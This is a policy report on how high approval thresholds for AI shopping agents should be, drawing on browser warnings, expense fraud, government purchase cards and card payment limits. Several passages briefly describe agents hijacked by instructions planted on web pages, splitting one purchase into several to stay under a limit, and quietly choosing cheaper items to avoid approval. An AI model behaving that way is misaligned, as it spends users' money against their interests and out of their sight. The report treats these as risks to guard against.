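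Bursts of planted bad requests would be difficult to use for purchases. To raise the share of bad requests from 0.5% to 10%, a company would have to plant about 106 fake ones among every 1,000 real ones. An employee who approves 200 purchases a day could do a short practice round each morning, but this would make little sense for a household with eight requests a month. Planted errors are a good way to measure performance, but they don't reliably improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to a screening task was no better than having two people read each case.

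*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found more of the rare targets when those targets earned larger rewards, which suggests that a company could pay its reviewers for each bad purchase they stop. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If so, shorter sessions might help an employee with a long queue of requests, but they would matter less to a shopper who gets only one.

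### What it costs to ask less

Asking less often is the easiest remedy for companies to apply, and Google has tested it on a large scale. Weinberger and Felt varied how long Chrome stored a user's decision to visit a site despite an identity warning. They ran the experiment for three months before measuring, then recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. The regret rate in the table is the share of people who had dismissed a warning, saw it again after the stored decision expired, and this time turned back.

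| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Warnings that people heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The increase in the middle column comes partly from a change in which warnings people see, so it doesn't prove that they take more care when a browser interrupts them less. Chrome stopped warning people about sites they always visited anyway, and they were more likely to heed the warnings that remained. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real recovery in attention. The same problem would arise if a wallet raised its approval threshold and customers then refused a larger share of requests.

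Some of the people who regretted their decision would have changed it sooner if Chrome had asked again sooner. If the site was dangerous, they stayed exposed for as long as Chrome stored their decision. A wallet that stopped asking about a shop for three months after one approval would create the same risk, because that approval would authorize everything the agent bought there during that time.

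Google set Chrome to remember a user's decision about a warning for one week. This was the longest period that kept the rise in the regret rate within five points, the most Weinberger and Felt had decided to accept. When Chrome applied the rule to all its users in September 2015, people heeded 72% of warnings and the regret rate was 18%. Chrome also forgets a decision early if the site later proves its identity, because any warning after that would mean something had changed. A wallet could copy this by asking again when a familiar shop changes its payment details.

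Months after the change, Weinberger and Felt asked Americans how long Chrome would remember such a decision, and 60% said they didn't know. People who approve a shop "for now" may be just as unsure how long their approval lasts.

For purchases, the trade-off depends on whether you count the mistakes or the money involved. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 requests average $20, the other 200 average $200, and 0.5% of each group are bad. That makes four bad small purchases and one bad large one.

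| Policy | Catch rate | Bad purchases stopped | Loss prevented | Cost of the reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 60% | 3 | $168 | $140 |
| Review only purchases above $50 | 60% | 0.6 | $120 | $28 |
| Review only purchases above $50, with more care | 90% | 0.9 | $180 | $28 |

A $50 threshold saves money even if the reviewer becomes no more careful, because checking the small purchases costs $112 and prevents $48 in losses. If the reviewer does become more careful, the threshold also prevents more loss in total. But the reviewer stops fewer than one bad purchase instead of three. Small mistakes are the best early evidence that the agent misunderstood its user or that someone hijacked it, and with the threshold nobody sees them unless they read the receipts.

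Chrome eventually found a way to ask about more risks without asking more often. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that the browser would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site that doesn't use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. They scheduled the change for October 2026, with an earlier start in April for more than a billion people who had chosen stronger protection. In 2015, these warnings would have been too frequent to tolerate, because only 30% to 45% of page loads used HTTPS. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

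The Chrome team did this by making the risky case rare, exempting private networks, where the danger is smaller, and not repeating warnings about sites a user visits regularly. Shops and card networks could do the same for agents. If nearly every shop signed its carts and nearly every agent carried a record of what its user had authorized, a wallet could ask for approval of each purchase that lacked either one, even a $5 purchase, and most customers would hardly notice.

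## Expense reports and government purchase cards

Employers set dollar limits on staff spending long before anyone set them for AI agents. The longest record comes from the US federal government, which in 1994 set an amount below which staff may buy without comparing sellers. The government has no competitors and pays for its own bad purchases, so its record is a good test of whether limits rise even without competition.

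### How a company checks an expense claim

Suppose a sales representative takes a client to dinner for $180. Her company's limits depend on rank, so she might be able to spend $250 on a client without asking, her manager $2,000 and a director $20,000. She pays and files an expense report with a receipt, which the company requires for anything above a set amount. Her manager approves the report, perhaps along with a dozen others, and finance later checks a small sample of approved reports against the card statements.

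The manager reviews the dinner expense only after the restaurant has been paid. If the representative used her own card, she bears the cost when the manager refuses to reimburse her, which gives her a reason to follow the rules. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its user or employer would bear the cost.

US tax rules require a receipt for most travel expenses of $75 or more, a threshold that has not changed since the Internal Revenue Service raised it from $25 in 1995. Prices have more than doubled since, so $75 now buys about what $35 bought then. The threshold applies only to receipts, and companies can set their own spending limits.

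### How much gets past the approver

No one seems to have independently measured how many bad expense claims managers stop. Most available figures come from surveys by companies that sell expense software, and these companies benefit if managers look careless.

The best independent evidence covers frauds that managers missed. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyzes 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 306 (13%) involved expense fraud, in which employees claimed personal purchases as business costs, inflated real expenses, invented others or claimed the same one twice. The median loss was $36,000, typically $1,900 a month, and the median scheme lasted 18 months before anyone detected it.

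If the chance of getting caught were the same every month, a median of 18 months before detection would mean a chance of about 4% a month. That is a poor catch rate for a system in which a manager typically approves every report. The estimate may understate how often managers stop padded claims, because they refuse many without calling in an investigator. It may also be too high, because the data omit frauds that nobody discovers.

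The survey also compares organizations that had particular controls with those that didn't. These figures cover every kind of fraud by employees.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
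| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |

Surprise audits usually examine money that has already been spent, yet they are associated with about the same reduction in losses as management review. Neither control necessarily caused the reduction. Surprise audits were in place at 52% of organizations with 100 or more employees and 16% of smaller ones, so comparing organizations with and without them partly compares large organizations with small ones. Tips exposed 43% of frauds, compared with 13% for management review.

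### The federal limit from $2,500 to $15,000

Federal employees buy small items with purchase cards, which work like company credit cards. Below the "micro-purchase threshold", a cardholder may buy from one seller without competing quotes if the price seems reasonable. An approving official, often the cardholder's supervisor, signs off after the charge appears on the bank statement. The micro-purchase threshold is therefore similar to an approval threshold, because the government requires a check on price before the purchase only above that limit.

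The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists every change to the limit. The third and fourth columns below adjust it to September 2025 prices using the Consumer Price Index.

| Effective date | Limit | Real value when set | Real value just before the next change | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | $2,500 | $5,400 | $4,000 | A 1994 law created the limit |
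| September 2006 | $3,000 | $4,800 | $4,100 | Inflation |
| October 2015 | $3,500 | $4,800 | $4,400 | Inflation |
| August 2020 | $10,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 | Congress raised the limit |
| October 2025 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Still in force | Inflation |

Over almost 26 years, the limit lost about a fifth of its real value to inflation. The 2020 increase then nearly tripled it. The limit is now six times its original amount in dollars and about 2.8 times in real terms, and nearly all of the real increase came from one decision by Congress.

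The 2025 increase, which the Federal Register (2025) records as an inflation adjustment, also outpaced inflation. Prices rose about 25% after August 2020, while the limit rose 50%. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials must adjust such limits every five years using the Consumer Price Index. The law also requires them to round a limit of this size to the nearest $5,000. Congress had approved the $10,000 figure in December 2017, and inflation since then would have taken it to about $13,000, which rounds to $15,000. Rounding can also hold a limit down, as in the 2010 review, which left the limit at $3,000 although prices had risen since 2006.

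Some related limits have never changed. The limit is still $2,500 for services covered by federal wage rules and $2,000 for construction covered by similar rules. The $2,500 now buys what about $1,150 bought in December 1994. Congress excluded both limits from the inflation adjustments. Wage laws start to apply at these limits, so raising them would reduce paperwork for buyers but also remove a protection for workers.

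Emergency limits rose faster. In August 2002, a rule titled "Temporary Emergency Procurement Authority" let the Defense Department spend up to $15,000 per purchase on defense against terrorism or biological and chemical attacks. Later rules extended this power to other agencies, then to cyberattacks, foreign disaster aid and major disasters at home. The emergency limit is now $25,000 for purchases inside the United States and $40,000 abroad. Delay does much more harm in an emergency, which supports a higher limit but doesn't explain why a temporary power is still in force 24 years later.

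The limit is also a poor measure of how much people spent under it. Federal spending on purchase cards rose from $0.9 billion in 1994 to $17.8 billion in 2006, while the limit stayed at $2,500 until the last few days of that period.

### What auditors found on the cards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has tested government purchase cards repeatedly. For GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), auditors drew a random sample of purchases above $50 made between July 2005 and June 2006. They asked agencies to prove that someone had properly authorized each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. Agencies failed to prove at least one of these for an estimated 41% of purchases.

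The failure rate for purchases above the $2,500 limit was 48%, even though stricter rules applied to them. This was partly because GAO also checked these purchases for competing quotes. In one case, a cardholder at the Department of Homeland Security asked the colleague who wanted three computers to supply two "higher priced" quotes, so that the preferred seller would win. The file then met the requirement for three quotes, although nobody had compared prices.

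A missing document doesn't prove that a purchase was bad, but auditors also found fraud that approvers had passed. A postmaster used his card to subscribe to two dating services. For 15 straight months those were the only charges on his statement, and the Postal Service authorized and paid them all. An employee at the Department of Agriculture sent more than $642,000 to her live-in boyfriend over six years, until a whistleblower reported her.

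Overloaded reviewers were one cause. GAO's audit guide prescribes at most seven cardholders for each approving official. According to GAO's *Purchase Cards*, one person administered and oversaw all of the Coast Guard's card activity in 2005, more than $227 million.

The government responded to these findings by tightening controls rather than lowering the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* describes a 2012 law that required agencies to adopt specific safeguards. Card managers also gained better tools for blocking certain types of merchants and finding unusual transactions.

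GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found far fewer problems than earlier audits. GAO sampled 300 of the more than 17 million small purchases that agencies made in fiscal year 2014. About 22% had incomplete paperwork, and 11% lacked proper evidence that the approving official had signed off. Some officials signed only after GAO asked to see their approval. But only about 2% of purchases were improper, and GAO found little sign of fraud. Its search of riskier categories found no improper purchases.

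The two audits tested different things, so they can't show exactly how much the cards improved. The earlier one covered large purchases as well as small ones and didn't estimate a rate of fraud. Still, Congress approved the $10,000 limit in the same year that GAO published the better result. That timing fits the cost comparison, in which a limit rises after errors fall, although Congress may simply have wanted less paperwork.

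The savings from using cards also allow a rough check on the limit. The agency that runs the card program says that cards save $1.7 billion a year in administrative costs, or about $87 per transaction. If full paperwork added $87 to the cost of a purchase and caught half of all bad purchases, and 2% of purchases were bad, it would be worth its cost only for purchases above about $8,700. Most of the improper purchases in the sample were small mistakes or record-keeping gaps, such as a $2 charge approved in error, so the true rate of waste was probably lower and the sensible limit higher. The savings figure is generous, however, because it compares cards with an old paper system and comes from the program's own manager.

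### Purchases split by people

Like agents, people can split a purchase to stay under a limit, and federal rules forbid it. In GAO's 2008 audit, a cardholder at the Department of Agriculture bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three checks because it cost more than the maximum for one. The cardholder also did not get a waiver that agency policy required.

The 2017 audit found one split purchase in its random sample of 300. By the usual statistics, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, or some 270,000 purchases a year. Random samples are also a weak way to find splits, because each part looks like an ordinary purchase. An auditor has to compare payments to the same seller over several days, which software can do for every cardholder at once.

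Some buyers legally avoid a limit by buying less. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) studied a second federal limit, above which officers must follow a much longer process with formal proposals and scoring. Below it, they can work from informal quotes. Contracts clustered just under $100,000 until the limit rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in October 2010, and then they clustered just under $150,000.

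Carril tested whether officers were splitting contracts to stay under the limit. The cluster of contracts just below the limit was almost the same among offices that bought from a given firm only once that year, and those offices can't have been splitting work with that firm. If officers had been splitting contracts, the number of contracts should also have fallen after the limit rose, but it increased. Offices had therefore been shrinking some contracts and abandoning others. A shopping agent that needs approval above $50 might similarly choose a $49 grinder over a better one at $55, and its user would never learn about the $55 one.

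### What happened when buyers got more freedom

Carril used the change in the limit to estimate the effect of the stricter rules. He estimated what would have happened without the change from how the number of contracts changed at sizes far from either limit. The higher limit led to about 4,100 extra contracts a year and raised spending on mid-sized contracts by around 9%, or more than $500 million.

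Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, which were exempt from the stricter rules, also went better. Their cost overruns were on average about $2,800, or 32%, smaller. Delays were 5.7 days, or 7%, shorter, and the chance that the government ended the contract early fell by a similar proportion. One possible reason is that officers used their judgment to choose suppliers they knew to be reliable, while the formal process favored firms that were good at paperwork.

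Carril's measures show whether a contract ran late or over budget, but not whether the government paid a fair price or needed the goods, so some of the extra $500 million may have been waste. The newly simplified contracts also included some that nobody would have signed under the old rules, so the two groups differ. Carril argues that this would, if anything, make the simplified contracts look worse, because the rules exist to screen out wasteful purchases.

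To find the best limit, Carril built a model in which some officers act in the government's interest and others overpay, through corruption or laziness. The model fit the data best when the first group handled about 82% of contracts and the stricter rules cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract. With those values, the best limit was $345,000. The government raised the actual limit to $250,000 in 2020 and $350,000 in 2025. Carril estimated the model on data from before the 2010 change, so in today's prices his figure would be more than $500,000.

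An experiment in Pakistan gives stronger evidence because it gave officers more freedom at random. Economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the government of Punjab and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Normally, government auditors had to approve an officer's purchase before the state would pay. The researchers gave one group of officers more authority, including cash they could spend without that approval. A second group received bonuses for good performance, a third received both, and a fourth received neither.

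Officers with more authority paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The effect was larger where the local auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, probably because sellers charge more when they expect to wait for payment. Bonuses alone did little, except where the auditor didn't delay approvals. *Autonomy*, the researchers' summary of the experiment on VoxDev, concludes that in many places checking purchases in advance is "probably doing more harm than good".

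Looser limits could still invite corruption, which is difficult to observe. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, used confidential Italian records of firms and officials under investigation for corruption. It compared contracts on either side of the limits below which officials had more discretion. Officials used discretion much more during the 2000s, but this led to only a minimal increase in contracts won by firms under investigation. Police don't investigate every corrupt firm, so the increase in contracts won by corrupt firms could have been larger.

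These studies are the best evidence that a higher limit can be right, and the benefits in the first two came from removing expensive or slow checks. The stricter US rules cost about a tenth of the value of a typical contract near the limit, and the Pakistani approvals could take months. Approving an agent's order on a phone takes very little time or money by comparison, so the results apply best to companies that send every purchase through several departments.

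The people in these studies also had careers and reputations to protect, and they knew things their supervisors didn't, such as which local supplier delivers on time. An agent may know more than its user about prices, but a planted instruction can make it act against that user's interests mid-task. Carril's best limit depends on the share of buyers who act in their employer's interest, and nobody has a comparable estimate for shopping agents.

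### Checking afterwards instead of before

An organization that raises a limit can replace some of the lost approvals with audits. The Punjab study recommends giving buyers more freedom and checking their purchases rigorously afterward. GAO leans toward prevention, which it says is generally the best use of resources. It warns against "pay-and-chase", in which an agency pays first and then tries to recover the money.

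An example shows why both can be right. Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchases of $200 and 1% of them are bad. Approving every purchase in advance at $2 each costs $2,000, and saves $1,000 if reviewers catch half of the bad ones. Auditing one purchase in ten afterwards at $10 each costs $1,000 and finds about one bad purchase. Even if the shop refunds 80% of the price, the company gets back only $160, so audits of purchases this small cost far more than they recover.

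Audits also measure the error rate, which a tired approver can't do, and they catch repeated errors. If an agent orders the wrong printer ink every week and an auditor checks one order in ten, the auditor will first see the mistake on the tenth order, on average. The company can then correct the agent's instructions to prevent later mistakes.

Audits also deter employees, who can be fired if a surprise audit catches them. In ACFE's cases, employers fired 68% of the people responsible. An agent has no job to lose, but a company can correct every copy of it at once, which it can't do with staff. Audits are least useful against a single large loss, such as a hijacked agent spending its whole budget in an hour.

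GAO's 2017 results suggest that good records are easy to keep when software collects them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which tracked each purchase online from start to finish, had a documented request for all 100 of its sampled purchases. The Defense Department lacked proper documentation of the request for about 16%. The Interior Department had dropped the requirement for most small purchases, arguing that staff in the field couldn't wait, and had no such record for 17 of the 21 purchases GAO sampled. GAO warned that this could let fraud go unnoticed, though 21 purchases are too few to show whether it did. AI agents already produce such records automatically, so the auditor's main problem is deciding whether to trust text that the agent wrote.

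Reviewing many purchases together can also reveal waste that approvers would miss because each purchase looks reasonable on its own. One regional Veterans Affairs office analyzed its card data and found that it was buying wheelchair ramps one at a time when a standing agreement with a supplier would cost less. According to POGO's *Purchase cards cut red tape but not spending*, the switch saved $1.1 million.

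## Card payments without a PIN in Britain and without a code in India

The US government sets purchase limits for its own staff, while banks that compete for customers apply the limits on card payments. In Britain, a shopper can tap a card to pay up to a set amount without typing a PIN. In India, a subscription can charge a card up to a set amount without the customer entering a new one-time code. A PIN or code proves who is paying, whereas an approval request lets someone decide whether to buy. But people want card limits and approval thresholds raised for the same reason, convenience, and the British card industry publishes how much thieves take without a PIN.

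### From £10 to £100

Britain has raised its contactless limit five times since 2007, and each rise outpaced inflation. The third column gives the limits in October 2021 prices, adjusted using the Consumer Prices Index.

| Date | Limit | In October 2021 prices | Who decided, and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | £10 | £14 | The card industry, to replace cash for small purchases |
| 2010 | £15 | £19 | The industry, citing typical purchase sizes and demand |
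| 2012 | £20 | £24 | The same |
| September 2015 | £30 | £34 | The same, with contactless use growing quickly |
| April 2020 | £45 | £47 | The industry, during the pandemic |
| October 2021 | £100 | £100 | The government and regulator raised the legal cap, and the industry followed |

Britain's limit on card payments without a PIN rose tenfold in 14 years, or about sevenfold after inflation. The last increase accounted for more than half of the real rise. Similarly, one decision by Congress accounts for most of the rise in the federal micro-purchase limit.

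According to UK Finance's *Contactless limit change FAQs* (2020), banks and card networks agreed on each of the earlier limits after consulting retailers and looking at consumer research. They were already considering an increase when Covid-19 arrived, and brought it forward to help people who preferred to tap. UK Finance is the banks' trade body, so this is the industry's own account.

Before 2020, the industry's £30 limit was well below the legal ceiling, which EU rules set at €50, or about £45. The 2020 increase raised the limit to that ceiling. In March 2021, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payments, raised the ceiling to £100. According to DLA Piper's *Contactless payments limit to be raised to £100* (2021), the Chancellor said this would protect jobs by boosting retail. The industry adopted the £100 limit on October 15. UK Finance's chief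 executive said the new limit would cover a weekly shop or a tank of fuel, as FinTech Futures' *UK contactless payment limit rises from £45 to £100* reports.

The EU's limit was still €50 in March 2025, when the FCA compared it with Britain's. Britain and the EU had started with the same rule and similar technology, so popular demand for convenience doesn't raise a limit unless someone with the power to change it also wants to.

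### How much a thief can spend

A limit on each payment doesn't stop a thief from tapping a stolen card many times, so British rules also limited contactless payments made since the cardholder last proved their identity, usually with a PIN. According to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), each bank chose to cap these payments at either £300 in total or five in a row. The next payment then needed a PIN, which reset the count.

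The choice between the two versions matters more as the single-payment limit rises. The table shows the most a thief could spend, starting just after the owner used the PIN.

| Single-payment limit | With a cap on the total | With a cap on the number of taps |
|---|---|---|
| £30, before April 2020 | About £130 | £150 |
| £45, from April 2020 | About £130 | £225 |
| £100, from October 2021 | £300 | £500 |
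| £200, if the other caps had stayed the same | £300 | £1,000 |
| £200, with the higher caps the FCA floated in 2025 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

When the limit on a single payment rose from £30 to £45, the most someone could spend before having to enter a PIN rose by half at banks that limited the number of taps and stayed the same at banks that capped the total. In 2021, the government raised both the single-payment limit and the cap on the total, which went from £130 to £300, so the maximum more than doubled at both kinds of bank.

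The owner's taps also count toward the £300, so a thief usually gets less. If the owner makes only small payments, an average of about £150 remains at a random moment.

A cap on total spending interrupts most honest shoppers less often than a limit on the number of taps, and it also limits the worst loss more tightly. The average contactless payment is just under £18, according to Which?, the consumer organisation. Someone who makes payments of that size needs a PIN after five taps, or about £90, under the five-tap rule, and after 16 taps under the £300 rule.

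Data on stolen cards suggest that these controls worked, because the average loss per card hardly changed after the single-payment limit more than doubled. Calculated from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the average loss per lost or stolen card that thieves used was £237 in 2021, £250 in 2022 and £244 in 2025. These figures include cash withdrawals and purchases with a stolen PIN, though, so contactless losses could have changed more.

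### Fraud before and after the increases

Contactless fraud grew in pounds but fell as a share of spending. The table gives the loss per £100 of contactless spending.

| Period | Limit | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £20, then £30 from September | 3.6p |
| 2016 | £30 | 2.7p |
| First half of 2019 | £30 | 2.7p |
| First half of 2022 | £100 | 1.5p |
| First half of 2025 | £100 | 1.2p |

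The first two figures come from the BBC's *Contactless payment fraud soars to £7m*. Losses rose from £2.8 million to almost £7 million in a year, but contactless spending more than tripled, from £7.75 billion to £25.2 billion. The next two come from a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The answer also gives £15.4 million of fraud on £117 billion of spending for the first half of 2022, which works out at 1.3p per £100 spent, not 1.5p. At either rate, fraud per pound spent had fallen by about half since 2019, while the limit had more than tripled. The 2025 figure is from UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025*, which puts the rate for all card fraud at 6.9p.

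The fall in the fraud rate doesn't show that higher limits are harmless. Over the same years, banks got better at spotting unusual payments, and millions of careful people started tapping for small purchases, which added a great deal of honest spending. The earlier figures also include phone payments, which usually need a fingerprint or face scan, so more of them would bring down the average rate even if cards became no safer.

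Total contactless fraud reached £46.8 million in 2025, about a third more than in 2022. All fraud in British shops, whether or not the thief used a PIN, was 34% higher in 2025 than in 2019, but prices rose by about 28% over that period, so fraud barely grew in real terms. Shop fraud did jump from £48.3 million in 2021 to £72.0 million in 2022, the first full year of the £100 limit, but 2019 is a better baseline because shops were closed for much of 2020 and 2021.

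These rates can go into the cost comparison for approvals. If typing a PIN takes five seconds and the shopper's time is worth £20 an hour, each PIN costs just under 3p. If PINs stop 90% of fraud that would otherwise cost 1.2p per £100 spent, they save more than they cost only on purchases above about £260, which is far higher than any limit Britain has had.

A thief with a stolen card has little reason to buy a £3 coffee, so fraud is probably concentrated just under the limit. If payments near £100 were five times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, the sensible limit would be about £50. The average fraud rate also comes from a system in which the £100 limit and the PIN checks were already stopping some thieves, so it can't be used to predict what would happen at £500.

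### The regulator removes its limits

In 2025, the FCA set out to loosen the contactless limits further, after the Prime Minister asked regulators to help the economy grow. Its March engagement paper cited higher prices since 2021, the growing use of phone payments, which had no such limit, and the possibility that quicker payments would bring shops more sales. The paper noted that the United States, Singapore and Canada leave limits to the industry, and that Canada's usual limit is C$250 (£135). It also reported that contactless fraud was £41.5 million in 2023, about 6% of all unauthorised payment fraud.

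The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) reports that 84% of the 155 public responses to the final consultation opposed the idea. In the earlier round, 78% had wanted no change. Most objectors worried about fraud, and many wanted to set their own limits. Consumer groups also worried about fraud, and the two retail trade associations that responded disagreed with each other. People who write to a regulator aren't a random sample, but a larger poll pointed the same way. Martin Lewis, the founder of MoneySavingExpert, asked his followers on X what limit they would choose. Of about 9,500 who answered, 57% said £100, 12% said £40, and 31% wanted £200 or £500, according to White (2026), in *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit*.

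Payment companies generally supported the change. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to FCA CP CP25 24 Quarterly Consultation Paper No. 49* (2025) backed an exemption based on risk instead of fixed amounts. But several companies wanted the industry to keep one common limit, because they thought shoppers and shops would be confused if every bank chose its own.

The FCA went ahead, and since March 19, 2026, a bank may allow a contactless payment of any size without a PIN if it has reasonable grounds to consider the payment low-risk. The caps of £300 and five taps are no longer compulsory either, though banks may keep them. Banks must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to be careful. As concessions, the FCA delayed the change by three months and advised banks more firmly to consider letting customers set their own limits.

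The FCA acknowledged that most public respondents disagreed, but said their objections assumed banks would raise their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't address what happens to fraud once banks do raise them. The FCA promised to monitor fraud and act if it rose, but the cost-benefit analysis did not quantify the possible losses, and neither supporters nor opponents had supplied data.

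### What the banks have done since

Banks didn't use their new freedom. White asked 20 large banks and card companies about their plans in March 2026, and none of the 17 that replied was making an immediate change. Which? got the same answer from 13 companies, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Monzo, NatWest and American Express. After UK Finance published its fraud report in June, FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* still referred to "the current £100 limit".

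This is the clearest case so far of competing firms leaving a limit alone when they could have raised it. A bank could have advertised a £200 contactless limit to attract customers from other banks. The industry body UK Finance told City AM that consumers weren't widely asking for higher limits (*Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers*). The companies also want a common limit, which discourages any one bank from raising its own first.

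Liability probably matters too, because a bank that raised its limit would pay for the extra fraud, while shops would get much of the benefit from faster queues. The law lets banks charge customers for the first £35 of unauthorised card fraud, but Which? finds that they rarely do.

Phone payments also remove much of the pressure to raise the limit on card payments without a PIN. Someone who wants to spend £150 without typing a PIN can already do it with a fingerprint on a phone, and the check is so quick that people hardly notice it. Many customers who would have wanted a higher limit therefore don't need one. However, 59% of card users made no phone payments in 2023.

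The banks made their decision less than a year ago, and several told Which? that they were keeping their limits under review. Meanwhile, inflation is lowering the limit in real terms. By March 2026, £100 bought about a fifth less than it had in October 2021.

Most big banks let customers lower their contactless limit or turn contactless off, but fewer than 1% of customers with these options have used them, according to industry feedback to the FCA, although 12% of respondents to the poll on X said they would prefer a £40 limit. Even people with a definite preference mostly stay with the default, so whoever sets the default threshold for a shopping agent will in practice decide it for nearly everyone.

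### India's limit for repeating payments

India requires a second proof of identity for most online card payments, usually a one-time code that the bank sends to the customer's phone. That doesn't suit a monthly subscription, because the customer isn't there to type the code. In August 2019, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, allowed recurring card payments of up to ₹2,000 each (about $28 at the time) without a new code.

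The customer still enters a code to set up the arrangement and, if the amount varies, also chooses a maximum. At least 24 hours before each charge, the bank sends a notice with the amount and the merchant's name, and the customer can refuse that payment or cancel the arrangement. Every payment above the limit needs a code.

| In force from | Limit without a code | Reason the Reserve Bank gave |
|---|---|---|
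| September 2019 | ₹2,000 | To make small repeating payments convenient and safe |
| January 2021 | ₹5,000 | To encourage digital payments |
| June 2022 | ₹15,000 | Requests to cover larger bills, such as insurance premiums and school fees |
| December 2023 | ₹100,000 for mutual funds, insurance premiums and credit card bills; ₹15,000 for the rest | Many of these payments exceeded ₹15,000, and few customers were using the system for them |

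India's general limit rose 7.5-fold in less than three years, while consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between the first change and the last. India therefore fits the expectation of rising limits better than Britain does. One central bank sets the limits for every bank, so they rose without competition between rule-setters.

The Reserve Bank postponed the deadline for banks and merchants to comply with the stricter requirements until the end of September 2021. Many subscriptions still stopped working when it passed, because companies hadn't connected their systems. The Reserve Bank tripled the limit about eight months later, although it said the increase was needed to cover larger bills.

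The last two increases were made because of demand and take-up, not a measured fall in fraud. Raising the limit for those reasons may still be sensible, since a day's notice lets customers stop a wrong charge before any money moves. But the notice works only if people read it, and approval fatigue can set in here too.

The 2023 increase applied only to certain kinds of payment, including insurance premiums and credit card bills. A premium goes to an insurer the customer has already chosen, and a thief cannot easily profit by paying someone else's credit card bill. The Reserve Bank allowed much larger sums for these payments, where a wrong payment was less likely to be lost for good.

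### How far this applies to shopping agents

When a British shopper taps a card in a shop, they have chosen the goods themselves, so the only doubt is whether the card is theirs, which a PIN settles. When an agent shops, the card is nearly always the right one, but the agent may have bought the wrong thing, and a PIN can't check for that.

Contactless fraud of 1.2p per £100 is therefore a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes. The 1% error rate in the earlier examples would mean £1 of bad purchases per £100, about 80 times as much. Fraud is also easier to recognise than an agent's mistake. Cardholders know they didn't buy £90 of vodka in another city, but they may never find out that an agent paid £90 for headphones that another shop sold for £70.

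A thief also has to get hold of each card, whereas one planted instruction on a popular web page could mislead thousands of agents on the same day. British banks bear most contactless losses, while Link's terms make the customer pay for nearly all of an agent's mistakes. The banks' caution since March 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how firms that don't pay for errors would behave.

Agents' purchases are more like online payments than contactless ones, and Britain has been stricter with online payments. Customers can make small online payments without proving their identity, up to £25 each and £85 in total or five payments in a row. The FCA's December 2025 decision did not change these limits. If banks treated an agent's purchases like other online payments, £25 would be a better starting point than £100.

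Criminals have also adapted to checks on online payments. There were 44% more card fraud cases in 2025 than in 2018, although total losses were 11% lower. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance says one-time codes and similar checks reduced the average loss, but criminals get round them by tricking people into revealing the codes. A firm that requires approval only for large purchases should expect attackers to try many small ones.

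A cap on the total since the last check would help with that, and it is the British control agents could copy most directly. Suppose the wallet of the household with a $50 threshold also requires approval whenever unapproved purchases since the last approval would exceed $150. The agent buys ink for $32, and the user then approves the $80 grinder, which resets the count. The $50 charger and the first two $40 orders of paper bring the count to $130. The third order would bring it to $170, so the user gets an approval request and can see that the agent has split one purchase into three.

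The $500 monthly budget would not have caught this, because the month's spending had reached only $282. Unlike the budget, the cap counts only spending that nobody has reviewed, and a single approval lets the agent continue. The cap would have added one request to the two the household received that month.

Britain also ties the limit for skipping identity checks on larger online payments to a bank's fraud rate. According to the FCA, a bank may use this exemption only while its fraud rate stays below a reference level. If the rate rises above that level, the bank must tell the FCA and stop using the exemption until it has brought the rate back down. The new contactless rule has no such trigger. The FCA considered reference rates for it, but settled on guidance that a significant increase in fraud could mean a bank is allowing payments it shouldn't.

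A wallet could adopt the online version by publishing the share of unapproved purchases that its customers return or dispute, and resetting the threshold to zero whenever that share passed a fixed level. The threshold could then rise as agents improved and fall if they got worse. But the published share would leave out mistakes that customers never notice.
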